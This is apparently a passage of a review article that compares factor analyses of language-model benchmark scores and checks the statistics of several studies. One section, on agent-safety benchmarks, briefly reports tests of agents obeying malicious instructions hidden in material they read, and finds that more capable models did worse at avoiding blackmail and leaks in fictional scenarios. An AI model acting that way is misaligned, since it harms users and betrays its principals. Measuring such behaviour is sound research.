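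The three factors also depend on very few models. In the scores published by Burnell and colleagues, the two largest InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions) scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance.

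Instruction tuning explains much of this. Across the 29 models, it correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor. In 2022 only some developers had begun to tune their models this way, which separated two groups of tasks whose scores might otherwise have correlated. The three-factor solution also fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when analysts usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which also produced three factors, with largely the same tasks on each.

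### Open-weight models in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Ilić applied the same method to all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran for models with public weights. The models had from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. The starting battery had 60 subtests: the 57 subjects of MMLU, the commonsense test HellaSwag, the science test ARC Challenge, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

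Ilić kept a subtest only if at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. Most questions offer four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. Of the 23 subtests with published loadings, 20 are MMLU subjects. One factor accounted for 85.4% of the total variance, and the mean correlation was 0.84, the same as for GLUE.

The match between the two leaderboards is only a limited replication, because the second battery is nearly as narrow as the first. Most of it consists of multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, and the filter removed the subjects on which weak models were guessing. The subtests that differ most from the rest have the lowest loadings: 0.57 for TruthfulQA and 0.74 for college mathematics, against 0.98 for marketing. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten subtests at random, extracted a factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated at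 0.99 on average. This shows that the factor is stable across samples of MMLU subjects, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks of other kinds.

A year later Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used Hugging Face's data again, with a more varied set of tests and stricter selection of models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models on 8 March 2024. Many models were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates and then any model whose name and parameter count closely matched another's, which left 591. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results, so duplicates seem to have had little effect on these results.

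Their 12 tests were HellaSwag, GSM8K, Winogrande (a sentence-completion test), and nine groups of MMLU questions. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The researchers had expected four group factors beneath a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. They settled on a bifactor model in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the six tests of knowledge and reading also load on a narrower one.

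The general factor in that model accounted for 65.6% of the total variance. Most of the drop from 85.4% comes from the method. A bifactor model assigns to the narrower factor whatever the knowledge and reading tests share beyond the general factor, whereas PC1 includes much of it. A mean correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests means that PC1 captures at least 75% of the variance.

The remaining difference from 2023 probably reflects the new battery. Ilić and Gignac published the full correlation matrix, so it is possible to compare subsets of tests on the same 591 models:

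| Tests | Number | Mean correlation | Minimum PC1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 12 | 0.73 | 75% |
| Knowledge, reading and commonsense | 7 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 0.64 | 71% |

The seven tests without mathematics are the closest to Ilić's 2023 battery, and they correlate more strongly than that battery did. The five mathematics tests lower the average, partly because four of them are noisy, with 29 to 53 questions each and reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.93. Spearman's correction raises the mean correlation among the mathematics tests from 0.64 to about 0.75, still well below 0.91, so at least some of the gap probably reflects real differences between models in particular mathematical skills. GSM8K also requires a worked answer, while the MMLU questions are multiple-choice.

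Ilić and Gignac note that the battery has no spatial tests, which may have inflated the general factor. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

### Base models and chat models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a general capability score in *Safetywashing* to find out whether AI safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They standardised the scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and the medical test MedQA, and used PC1 as the general score. They analysed 27 base models, which have only been pre-trained on large amounts of text, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users.

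The first principal component (PC1) captured 78.3% of the variance for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models. These shares imply mean correlations of 0.76 and 0.68. Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 for the chat models, so the conversion works well on their data.

The gap between the groups fits the pattern in HELM, where instruction tuning improved some abilities and harmed others. If each developer tunes differently, chat models could have more uneven strengths than their base models. The samples are too small to confirm this. The difference between 0.76 and 0.68 is only about 0.6 standard errors on Fisher's scale, if each mean is treated as a single correlation.

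Differences in model size probably account for much of both shares. The chat models ranged from a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, with a capability score of −7.56 in the published selection, to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, with a score of 4.85.

### Danish tests and newer models

Nearly all of these tests are in English. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, built a Danish benchmark with eight parts, including questions from the Danish citizenship test, news summaries, and replies to questions on Twitter. They left out models that handle only English. They mention 54 models in their methods section but analyse a matrix of 83. PC1 captured 75% of the variance, which implies a mean correlation of 0.71 between the parts.

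Their abstract gives a much higher figure, 95%, from a factor analysis with a different denominator. The first factor has an eigenvalue of 5.9 and the second 0.3. Dividing 5.9 by the sum of the two gives 95%, while dividing it by the eight parts of the benchmark gives 74%, in line with PC1. The 95% is therefore the first factor's share of the two factors' common variance, and it is not evidence that the factor is stronger in Danish than in English.

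Exposure to Danish is a plausible common cause of all eight scores in this battery, since a model that has seen little Danish text should do badly on every part, whatever its other abilities. The factor does not describe every model. DanskGPT-tiny Chat, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that specialises in Danish, did well at writing text but badly on knowledge and understanding. Some parts are very short, such as a fill-in-the-gap test with 33 questions, and noise from these would lower the share.

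The most recent of the large snapshots uses much harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took the scores of 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Parallel analysis selected a single factor, the one already mentioned with 75% of the total variance, and all ten benchmarks loaded highly on it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
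|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 0.825 |
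| τ-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.768 |

The pairwise products of these loadings imply a mean correlation of 0.75 and a PC1 share of about 77%. The battery has almost no tests in common with Ilić's 2023 battery except a descendant of MMLU, and it includes tasks in which the model takes actions over many steps. The mean correlation of 0.75 is a small drop from the 0.84 for a battery of 20 MMLU subjects and three other tests.

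### One factor, three factors or eight

In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and extracted eight factors. This result and the three factors found in HELM are mostly compatible with the studies that found one, because the number of factors doesn't determine how strong the largest one is.

The number and content of the benchmarks in a battery limit how many factors an analyst can find. A factor usually needs at least three tests to define it, so a battery of 44 benchmarks can support eight factors if several benchmarks test each skill, but a battery of eight or ten cannot.

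Suppose, for example, that 40 tests fall into eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between tests in the same group and 0.5 between tests in different groups. The largest eigenvalue is 21.7, the next seven are 1.7 each and the rest are 0.2. The Kaiser rule keeps eight factors, and PC1 captures 54% of the variance. With only one test from each group, all the correlations are 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 4.5 and the others are 0.5. The Kaiser rule then keeps one factor, and PC1 captures 56%. The models and their abilities are the same in both cases, and the general factor is almost equally strong.

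The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. The language modelling factor in HELM comes from four tasks that score how well a model predicts text or recognises grammatical sentences. Instruction tuning makes models worse at these tasks, and the later batteries have few or none of them. Without them, the factor would not appear.

The retention rule also makes a difference. Holm and colleagues ran the same factor analysis on their own benchmark and on four sets of public scores from January 2025, and compared the Kaiser rule with parallel analysis. ScandEval is a benchmark for Scandinavian languages, and HELM Lite is a shorter successor to HELM:

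| Score matrix | Models × tests | First factor's share of summed eigenvalues | Factors, Kaiser rule | Factors, parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish benchmark | 83 × 8 | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 × 8 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, full | 199 × 24 | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 × 10 | 78% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 × 6 | 97% | 1 | 2 |

Parallel analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard kept a second factor that accounted for only 3% of the summed eigenvalues. With thousands of models, random data produce very small factors, so even a tiny real factor passes the test, and passing it is a weak guide to importance.

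Ilić faced the same problem in 2023, when parallel analysis indicated two factors for the 1,232 models and the other rules indicated one. The two factors correlated at 0.8, and the second was the main factor only for TruthfulQA. Adding it raised the explained variance from 85.4% to 87%, so Ilić dropped it. In HELM the factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, which is much better evidence that they are separate. Both decisions were reasonable, but another analyst could have reported two factors for the leaderboard from the same scores.

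In the example with 40 tests, parallel analysis would probably reject most or all of the seven smaller factors if there were only 60 models, because random data of that size have a largest eigenvalue of about 3. The number of factors a study reports depends on its sample, its tests and its rule for counting factors as well as on the models, so it is a poor measure of whether the general factor is getting stronger.

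### A battery without a dominant factor

A single dominant factor does not always appear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had scores on every benchmark except AgentDojo, which only five completed.

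The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Parallel analysis of the 18 models' ranks on five variables kept no factors. If every pair of five variables correlated at 0.22, PC1 would explain 38% of the variance. In Krakauer's random data with five benchmarks and 19 models, the 95th percentile of PC1's share was 41%. Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about an underlying factor.

The benchmarks rank models differently because they reward different behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, at 0.89, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model too weak to finish the task looks as safe as one that refuses. An average of MMLU and GPQA scores correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional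 scenarios, where more capable models tended to do worse. Because some correlations are negative, Shalizi's guarantee of one dominant factor does not apply.

A benchmark's safety label does not determine how its scores correlate with capability. In Ren and colleagues' study, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers often use to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with the capability score at 0.79 and 0.62. Better answers score higher on both, so more capable models do better.

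The panel of 18 models also shows that correlations from small samples can be misleading. In the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to involve a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between a model's scores on the two. Across all 18, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and in a quarter of those sets the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value.

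### The figures side by side

The table lists the studies roughly in order of the models they cover. An asterisk marks a mean correlation calculated from a published share or set of loadings. PC1 shares marked "at least" are minimum values calculated from the mean correlation.

| Study | Year | Models | Tests | Published result | Mean correlation | PC1 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, GLUE | 2023 | 88 | 10 | One common factor, 85% | 0.84 | at least 86% |
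| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together | 0.56 | at least 58% |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023 | 1,232 | 23 | One common factor, 85.4% | 0.84 | at least 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor in a bifactor model, 65.6% | 0.73 | at least 75% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 2024 | 27 | 12 | PC1, 78.3% | 0.76* | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 2024 | 26 | 12 | PC1, 70.8% | 0.68 | 70.8% |
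| Holm and colleagues | 2024 | 83 | 8 | PC1, 75% | 0.71* | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 2025 | 60 | 44 | Eight factors | – | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 2026 | 156 | 10 | One common factor, 75% | 0.75* | at least 77% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 18 | 5 | No factor retained on ranks | 0.22 (median) | – |

Apart from HELM and the agent-safety panel, the mean correlations lie between 0.68 and 0.84. The two highest come from Ilić's early leaderboards, which also have the narrowest test batteries. From 2024 onwards the values are 0.73, 0.76, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.75, with no trend. Zhu's July 2026 leaderboard is close to the top of that range, at 0.775.

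The correlations do not establish a trend, because the direction depends on the starting point. They fall from 0.84 to about 0.75 starting from Ilić's leaderboards, but rise from 0.56 starting from HELM. The published percentages are even less reliable than the correlations because they were calculated differently. Three of the studies used Hugging Face's public scores, in 2023, March 2024 and January 2025, and reported figures of 85.4%, 65.6% and 97% for the largest factor. The first is a share of total variance from a one-factor model, the second comes from a bifactor model, and the third is a share of summed eigenvalues.

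Putting everything on the same scale removes that problem, but the PC1 share still depends on which tests are chosen. Among Ilić and Gignac's 591 models, the minimum PC1 share was 71% for the mathematics tests and 93% for the others. That 22-point gap, within one set of models, is larger than the full range of PC1 shares in the table, excluding HELM.

Sampling error is also large in the smaller studies. If the 0.68 for Ren and colleagues' chat models were a single correlation from 26 models, its 95% interval would run from 0.40 to 0.85. Every other mean correlation in the table falls inside that interval, except the 0.22 from the agent-safety panel. The calculated intervals for the larger leaderboards are much narrower, but they overstate the precision because many of the models are modified copies of the same few base models.

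The studies also differ in which models they cover and in the range of model sizes. Ilić's 2023 leaderboard consists of open-weight models, many of them small or adapted by hobbyists from other models. Holm and colleagues also included commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus. Burnell and colleagues used a mix of base and instruction-tuned models from a few large developers.

The dates in the table are publication dates, and each row mixes models of different ages. Burnell and colleagues' 29 models span 32 months, long enough for the shared upward trend in scores to raise the correlations. A leaderboard that keeps its old entries has the same problem, and it accumulates more old entries every year. Even if the newest models had become much more specialised, the gap between them and the hundreds of older models in the matrix could keep the first factor large.

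## Comparing cohorts of models released in different periods

Comparing PC1's share calculated separately for each cohort is a more direct test than lining up snapshots. Krakauer appears to be the only researcher to have published such a comparison for several benchmarks over more than two years. In his data, the share peaks in 2023 and early 2024 and then falls. The rise before the peak depends on three models, and the fall after it could be due to chance or to differences in the make-up of the cohorts.

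### Krakauer's four periods

The score matrix covers 39 models: 11 from Anthropic, 10 from OpenAI, 9 from Google and DeepMind, 5 from Meta, and 2 each from DeepSeek and Mistral. Most scores come from the developers' own reports, but Krakauer used Epoch AI's results for GPQA Diamond where a developer had not published a score. The matrix has scores in 246 of its 546 cells, or 45%, slightly more than the 42% Krakauer states. Only 22 models have scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and 19 of them also have a score on GPQA Diamond.

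He divides the history of these models into four "epochs", each with its own dominant way of building models. This section uses the word "period" instead, to avoid confusion with Epoch AI, which is one of his sources.

| Period | Dates | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2019 to February 2023 | Scaling laws and early training on human feedback |
| 2 | March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large dense models |
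| 3 | April to September 2024 | Competition among many labs, and mixture-of-experts models |
| 4 | September 2024 onwards | Models that reason at length before answering |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every word it processes, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

Krakauer ran a separate PCA on the four-benchmark battery for each period. The first four columns below come from his results, and the last two are a check on them.

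| Period | Models | Mean correlation | PC1's share | Mean squared correlation (approx.) | Mean squared correlation if the benchmarks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The mean squared correlation, which can be calculated from the eigenvalues, measures how closely the benchmarks are related, regardless of sign. Even unrelated benchmarks show some correlation in a small sample, and with n models their squared correlation averages 1 / (n − 1). The observed value is several times larger than that in Periods 2 and 3 but barely larger in Periods 1 and 4, so three or four models could produce shares like 79% and 64% even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The correlations in Periods 1 and 4 tend to be positive, which would not be expected from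 chance alone, but this is weak evidence with so few models. With four models, an observed correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of about −0.91 to 0.98. With three, Fisher's formula gives no interval because it divides by zero.

Period 4 is also an unusual group. Its four models include o1-preview, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. A low share in this group may only reflect the difference between two reasoning models and an ordinary one.

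On the five-benchmark battery, which adds GPQA Diamond, the share was 92% in Period 2 and 77% in Period 3, with seven models in each period. There are no five-benchmark figures for the other two periods. Krakauer's abstract describes a fall from 90% to 77%, but the 90% is the share for all 19 models pooled, not for an earlier period.

Krakauer also ran parallel analysis with 10,000 shuffled versions of the data. PC1's eigenvalue was well above the threshold in every analysis he could run, including Periods 2 and 3 on both batteries. The second component never reached the threshold, and came closest in a six-benchmark battery with nine models, where its eigenvalue was 1.49 and the threshold was 1.92.

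He could not run the test on Period 4, where he reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 and sees the first sign of a second factor. That value is too large, because the eigenvalues of a four-benchmark matrix add up to 4 and PC1's 64% share takes up 2.56, leaving 1.44 for all the other components together. The error is the same n / (n − 1) inflation that affects his Period 1 figure, and correcting it gives 1.41. Period 2 shows the same error, since his tables give its second eigenvalue as 0.28 in one place and 0.24 in another, a ratio of about 8 to 7. The corrected 1.41 still passes the Kaiser rule, but it is unremarkable because four models allow only three non-zero eigenvalues, which must average 1.33.

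### The cumulative window

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the four-benchmark PCA after each addition. PC1's share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Later in the sequence, the second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%, and the ratio of PC1's share to the second component's fell from 31 to 24.

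The window always includes the older models, which, as Krakauer points out, makes any later decline look smaller. The final share, 93.3%, is higher than the share in any single period.

The cumulative results also weaken the case for a rise. There were 18 steps between windows, so the first window must have held four models, the three from Period 1 and the earliest from Period 2. The three Period 1 models alone had a share of 79%, and adding one model raised it above 90%.

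Krakauer looked for a turning point with a CUSUM test, which keeps a running total of each value's deviation from the sequence's average. A long run of deviations in one direction suggests that the level has shifted. For PC1's share, the largest cumulative deviation came in early 2024, at the boundary between Periods 2 and 3, and only 0.4% of 10,000 random reorderings produced one as large. For the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, the proportion was below 0.1%.

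These p-values mean little. Each window shares all but one of its models with the next, so the sequence would be smooth even if nothing had changed, whereas a random reordering of it is jagged. Krakauer acknowledges the overlap and adds that the shuffling does not distinguish a trend over time from a change in structure. The test is also not evidence of a fall, because the largest shift in the sequence is upwards. The eigenvalue ratio jumped from about 12 to about 28 when models of the GPT-4 generation entered the window, and it was still 24 at the end.

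### A rotation and a new dimension

PC1 can also change direction, giving the benchmarks different weights, even if its share of the variance stays the same. Krakauer measured the angle between the PC1s of successive cumulative windows. With four benchmarks, the angle never exceeded 0.57 degrees. With five, most shifts were between 1 and 3 degrees, but adding DeepSeek V3 turned PC1 by 6.4 degrees. He calls this last shift "The Great Rotation" and suggests that the general factor turned towards knowledge and away from procedural tasks because models had begun to use tools for those tasks.

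A 6.4-degree rotation of the first principal component (PC1) is small. If PC1 captures 90% of the variance, a component with the old weights would still capture about 89%. The rotation also depends on one model. Krakauer removed each of the 19 models one at a time, and leaving out DeepSeek V3 rotated PC1 by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9. Leaving out GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1 rotated it by more than 3 degrees.

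His other evidence for the rotation is that HumanEval's weight in PC1 was 0.54 in Period 3 but only 0.20 in the six-benchmark battery. That battery adds MMLU-Pro, which is almost uncorrelated with HumanEval, has only nine models, and is not a later cohort.

Krakauer also reports that the participation ratio on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, which he interprets as a sign of a new dimension. The 1.9 cannot be right for the final window, because PC1 has 90% of the variance there. The ratio must then be between 1.22 and 1.23, however the remaining 10% is divided. A ratio of 1.9 would require PC1 to have about 71% or less. Elsewhere Krakauer gives 1.23 for the same 19 models, so the 1.9 is probably left over from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

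### Removing the trend over time

To separate the general factor from overall progress, Krakauer removed the date trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the PCA. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Removing the trend lowered PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four. Every correlation stayed positive, and parallel analysis still kept PC1 and rejected the second component. This is good evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of newer models being better at everything.

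He reports that the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 is the mean for a different battery of eight benchmarks. For the five-benchmark battery, a PC1 share of 90% with nearly equal weights implies a mean correlation of about 0.87. He also describes the 77% as comparable to the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac found for 591 models, but their figure is the general factor's share in a bifactor model, so it cannot be compared directly with a PC1 share.

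Krakauer relies mainly on the match between the detrended 77% and the 77% for Period 3. He argues that both calculations remove the effect of progress over time, that the match is no coincidence, and that 77% is therefore the current state of the field. However, the 19 detrended models include seven from Period 2, seven from Period 3 and five from the other two periods, so their share should be a blend of all four periods. If Period 2's share really was 92% among contemporaries, the blend should be above 77%, unless the other five models lowered it. A simpler explanation is that progress within Period 2, which lasted 13 months, inflated the 92%.

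### Negative correlations after removing PC1

Krakauer's most direct test of specialisation was to subtract PC1 from the five standardised scores of each of the 19 models and correlate the residuals. All ten correlations were positive before the subtraction. Afterwards, seven were negative and the mean of the ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a set of trade-offs, hidden by the general factor, in which improving in one area makes a model weaker in another.

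The subtraction itself produces the negative average. PC1 gives the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average score. The five residuals must then add up to about zero, and a model with a positive residual on one benchmark must have a negative one on another. If the residuals for K benchmarks add up to zero and have equal variances, their mean correlation is exactly

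−1 / (K − 1)

or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Five tests that measured a single ability plus independent random noise would give the same result, so the −0.24 is no evidence of trade-offs.

The formula fixes only the average residual correlation, so the pattern of individual correlations could still be informative. The residual correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The date-adjusted scores have the same pattern, with correlations of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.47 for the same three pairs. Krakauer concludes that a reasoning group (MATH and GPQA Diamond) and an execution group (GSM8K and HumanEval) lie beneath the general factor. That may be correct, but GSM8K and HumanEval are also the easier benchmarks. Strong models all score near the top of both, while MATH and GPQA Diamond still separate them, and this could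 produce the same two groups.

To test whether the pattern lasts, Krakauer removed each period's own PC1 and compared the residual correlations among four benchmarks in Periods 2 and 3. Four of the six benchmark pairs had the same sign in both periods, which he takes as evidence of a persistent structure. All four were negative and the other two pairs switched sign, so 10 of the 12 correlations were negative. Two unrelated cohorts with that proportion of negatives would agree on (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72%, of pairs on average. That is about 4.3 of the six, so four is about what chance would give.

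In an analysis of five benchmarks, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 in Period 2 to 0.13 in Period 3. Krakauer infers that labs had begun to specialise and that the group of reasoning benchmarks was splitting. With seven models in each period, the drop is about two standard errors on Fisher's scale, which is not unusual for the largest change among the ten pairs of benchmarks.

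### The explanation: shared scaling, then specialisation

Krakauer attributes the peak in Period 2 to every lab training larger dense models on more data, so that models differed mainly in how far they had scaled up. The four benchmarks had nearly equal weights in PC1, between 0.48 and 0.51. He attributes the fall to labs diverging as they adopted mixture-of-experts designs, long chains of reasoning, tools and special training for code. In Period 4 he sees a second dimension that separates models that search at length for an answer, and do well on MATH and GPQA Diamond, from those that rely on broad recall. He calls this second dimension only suggestive, and the results in general provisional, because the sample is small.

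The explanation is plausible, but its dates do not fit the data well. He places reasoning models in Period 4, so they cannot explain why the share had already fallen in Period 3. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model in his dataset, came out in December 2023, during Period 2. As he notes, the benchmarks test models without tools, so a shift towards tool use would affect these scores only indirectly.

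### The fall from Period 2 to Period 3

Periods 2 and 3 are the only pair with enough models to compare. PC1's share of the variance fell by 12 percentage points between them in the analysis of four benchmarks and by 15 in the analysis of five. These two results are not independent evidence, because they come from almost the same models and benchmarks.

Sampling error alone could explain the fall in mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.73. With eight models in one cohort and seven in the other, the difference on Fisher's scale is 0.54 and its standard error is 0.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.4. This treats each mean as a single correlation. Averaging six pairs cuts the standard error by about a quarter at correlations this high, but the p-value is still about 0.3.

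A true fall in the correlations would also not necessarily mean that models had become more specialised. If one factor accounts for what the benchmarks have in common, then 1 − r is the fraction of each benchmark's variance that is specific to it. Suppose the specific differences between models were the same size, in points, in both periods. For r to fall from 0.90 to 0.73, the total variance must have been 2.7 times as large in Period 2, and the standard deviation of the scores 1.6 times as large. Krakauer does not report standard deviations by period, but there are several reasons to expect a wider spread in Period 2:

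- **Release window.** Period 2 lasted 13 months and Period 3 six. With the slope of 20 points a year and the spread of 8 points among contemporaries that served as an example earlier, a Period 3 share of 80% corresponds to a Period 2 share of about 86%, with no change in how contemporaries' abilities are related. That is half of the observed gap.
- **Mix of models.** Krakauer rescales each model's position on PC1 from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 58, and Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, is at 0. Both belong to Period 2, so a large part of its spread comes from weak and strong models released within a few months of each other. They also contradict his statement that these scores rise steadily with release date.
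- **Less room at the top.** Mean performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, which leaves strong models less space to differ.

Sampling noise matters more when the spread of scores is narrower. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

The general factor may still have weakened between 2023 and 2024. The estimates fall on both batteries, and these objections do not rule out a real decline. But the decline is unproven, and the cohorts before and after it are too small, with complete scores for only three models released before March 2023 and four released after September 2024.

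### Selecting models by score instead of date

Other researchers have compared models by strength rather than release date, which may not be equivalent. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated the participation ratio for three leaderboards, first for all models and then for the half with the highest average scores. The ratio was much higher for the top half on all three, which means that the first factor was much weaker among the best models.

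Most or all of this comes from the selection. A model's average score nearly matches its position on PC1, so keeping the top half removes much of PC1's variance and leaves the variance of the other components almost unchanged. If positions on PC1 follow a normal distribution, the top half has 36% of the original variance. The last column below applies that reduction to the full leaderboard and assumes that the other components are equal in size.

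| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Models | Participation ratio, all models | Participation ratio, top half | Top half, expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

Selection alone would produce increases of about the observed size. Selection can also affect comparisons between cohorts. If evaluators mostly test the strongest models of recent years but a wider range of older ones, PC1's share of the variance will appear to fall.

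Performance is also an unreliable stand-in for time because the strength of the general factor does not change steadily as performance improves. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) sorted 4,576 models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and computed the participation ratio in a 500-model window moving up the ranking. The ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. A study could therefore find a stronger or weaker factor among better models, depending on which part of the ranking it covered.

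### Other comparisons by release date

Four other studies do sort models by date. None reports PC1's share across benchmarks for separate cohorts, but their results do not suggest a decline.

*Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) followed the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, which tests Korean-language models on five tasks. Park and Kim compared correlations between tasks over the first five months with those over the whole study, from September 2023 to August 2024, by which time 1,769 models had scores. The correlation between the Korean versions of TruthfulQA and HellaSwag rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Most of the other correlations barely changed. Park and Kim attribute the rise to the arrival of stronger models, particularly those with 7 billion parameters or more, which changed the mix of models. They also found low or even negative correlations among models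 with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The two samples overlap. If the first five months ended in January 2024, about 58% of the models in the full sample were already in the early one.

Sha and Zhao studied a single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where 134 coding agents (language models combined with software for reading and editing code) each attempted 500 tasks. They treated the tasks as the variables, so their participation ratio measures how many different ways the tasks separate the agents. It fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, and the mean correlation between pairs of agents rose from 0.43 in the early cohort to 0.55 in the late one. The fall looks like a strengthening general factor, the opposite of Krakauer's result, but it was at least partly a ceiling effect, as more tasks became easy for all the agents. The trend disappeared when Sha and Zhao restricted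 the analysis to the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20% between cohorts.

Wang split the 295 models with scores on 12 benchmarks into four groups by date, with about 74 models in each, far more than in Krakauer's periods. Wang then tested whether a small set of benchmarks chosen for one group would also represent the full battery in the others, and it did, retaining 93% to 97% of its coverage. The overlaps between benchmarks were therefore much the same in all four groups. However, Wang does not give PC1's share for each group, and it could have risen or fallen moderately even with similar overlaps.

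For models released since late 2024, the most useful evidence comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They ran every model themselves with the same settings, so differences between test harnesses cannot distort the comparison. Model rankings agreed about as closely between benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks for the same capability, as expected if there is a strong general factor.

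Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released from then on, a split that falls almost exactly at the start of Krakauer's Period 4. Eight of nine results about correlations held in both cohorts, and several were stronger among the newer models. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the general factor after 2024, although the open models in the sample range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range would keep the correlations high in both cohorts. The only other figure for these years comes from *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), which reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from 2024 to 2026.

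Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so anyone could calculate PC1's share on the 17 capability benchmarks for each cohort. The result would be much more precise than Krakauer's but would still not be conclusive about a change of the size he found. With 27 models in one cohort and 26 in the other, the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 for a single pair of benchmarks is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

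## Pooled data with release date or model size removed

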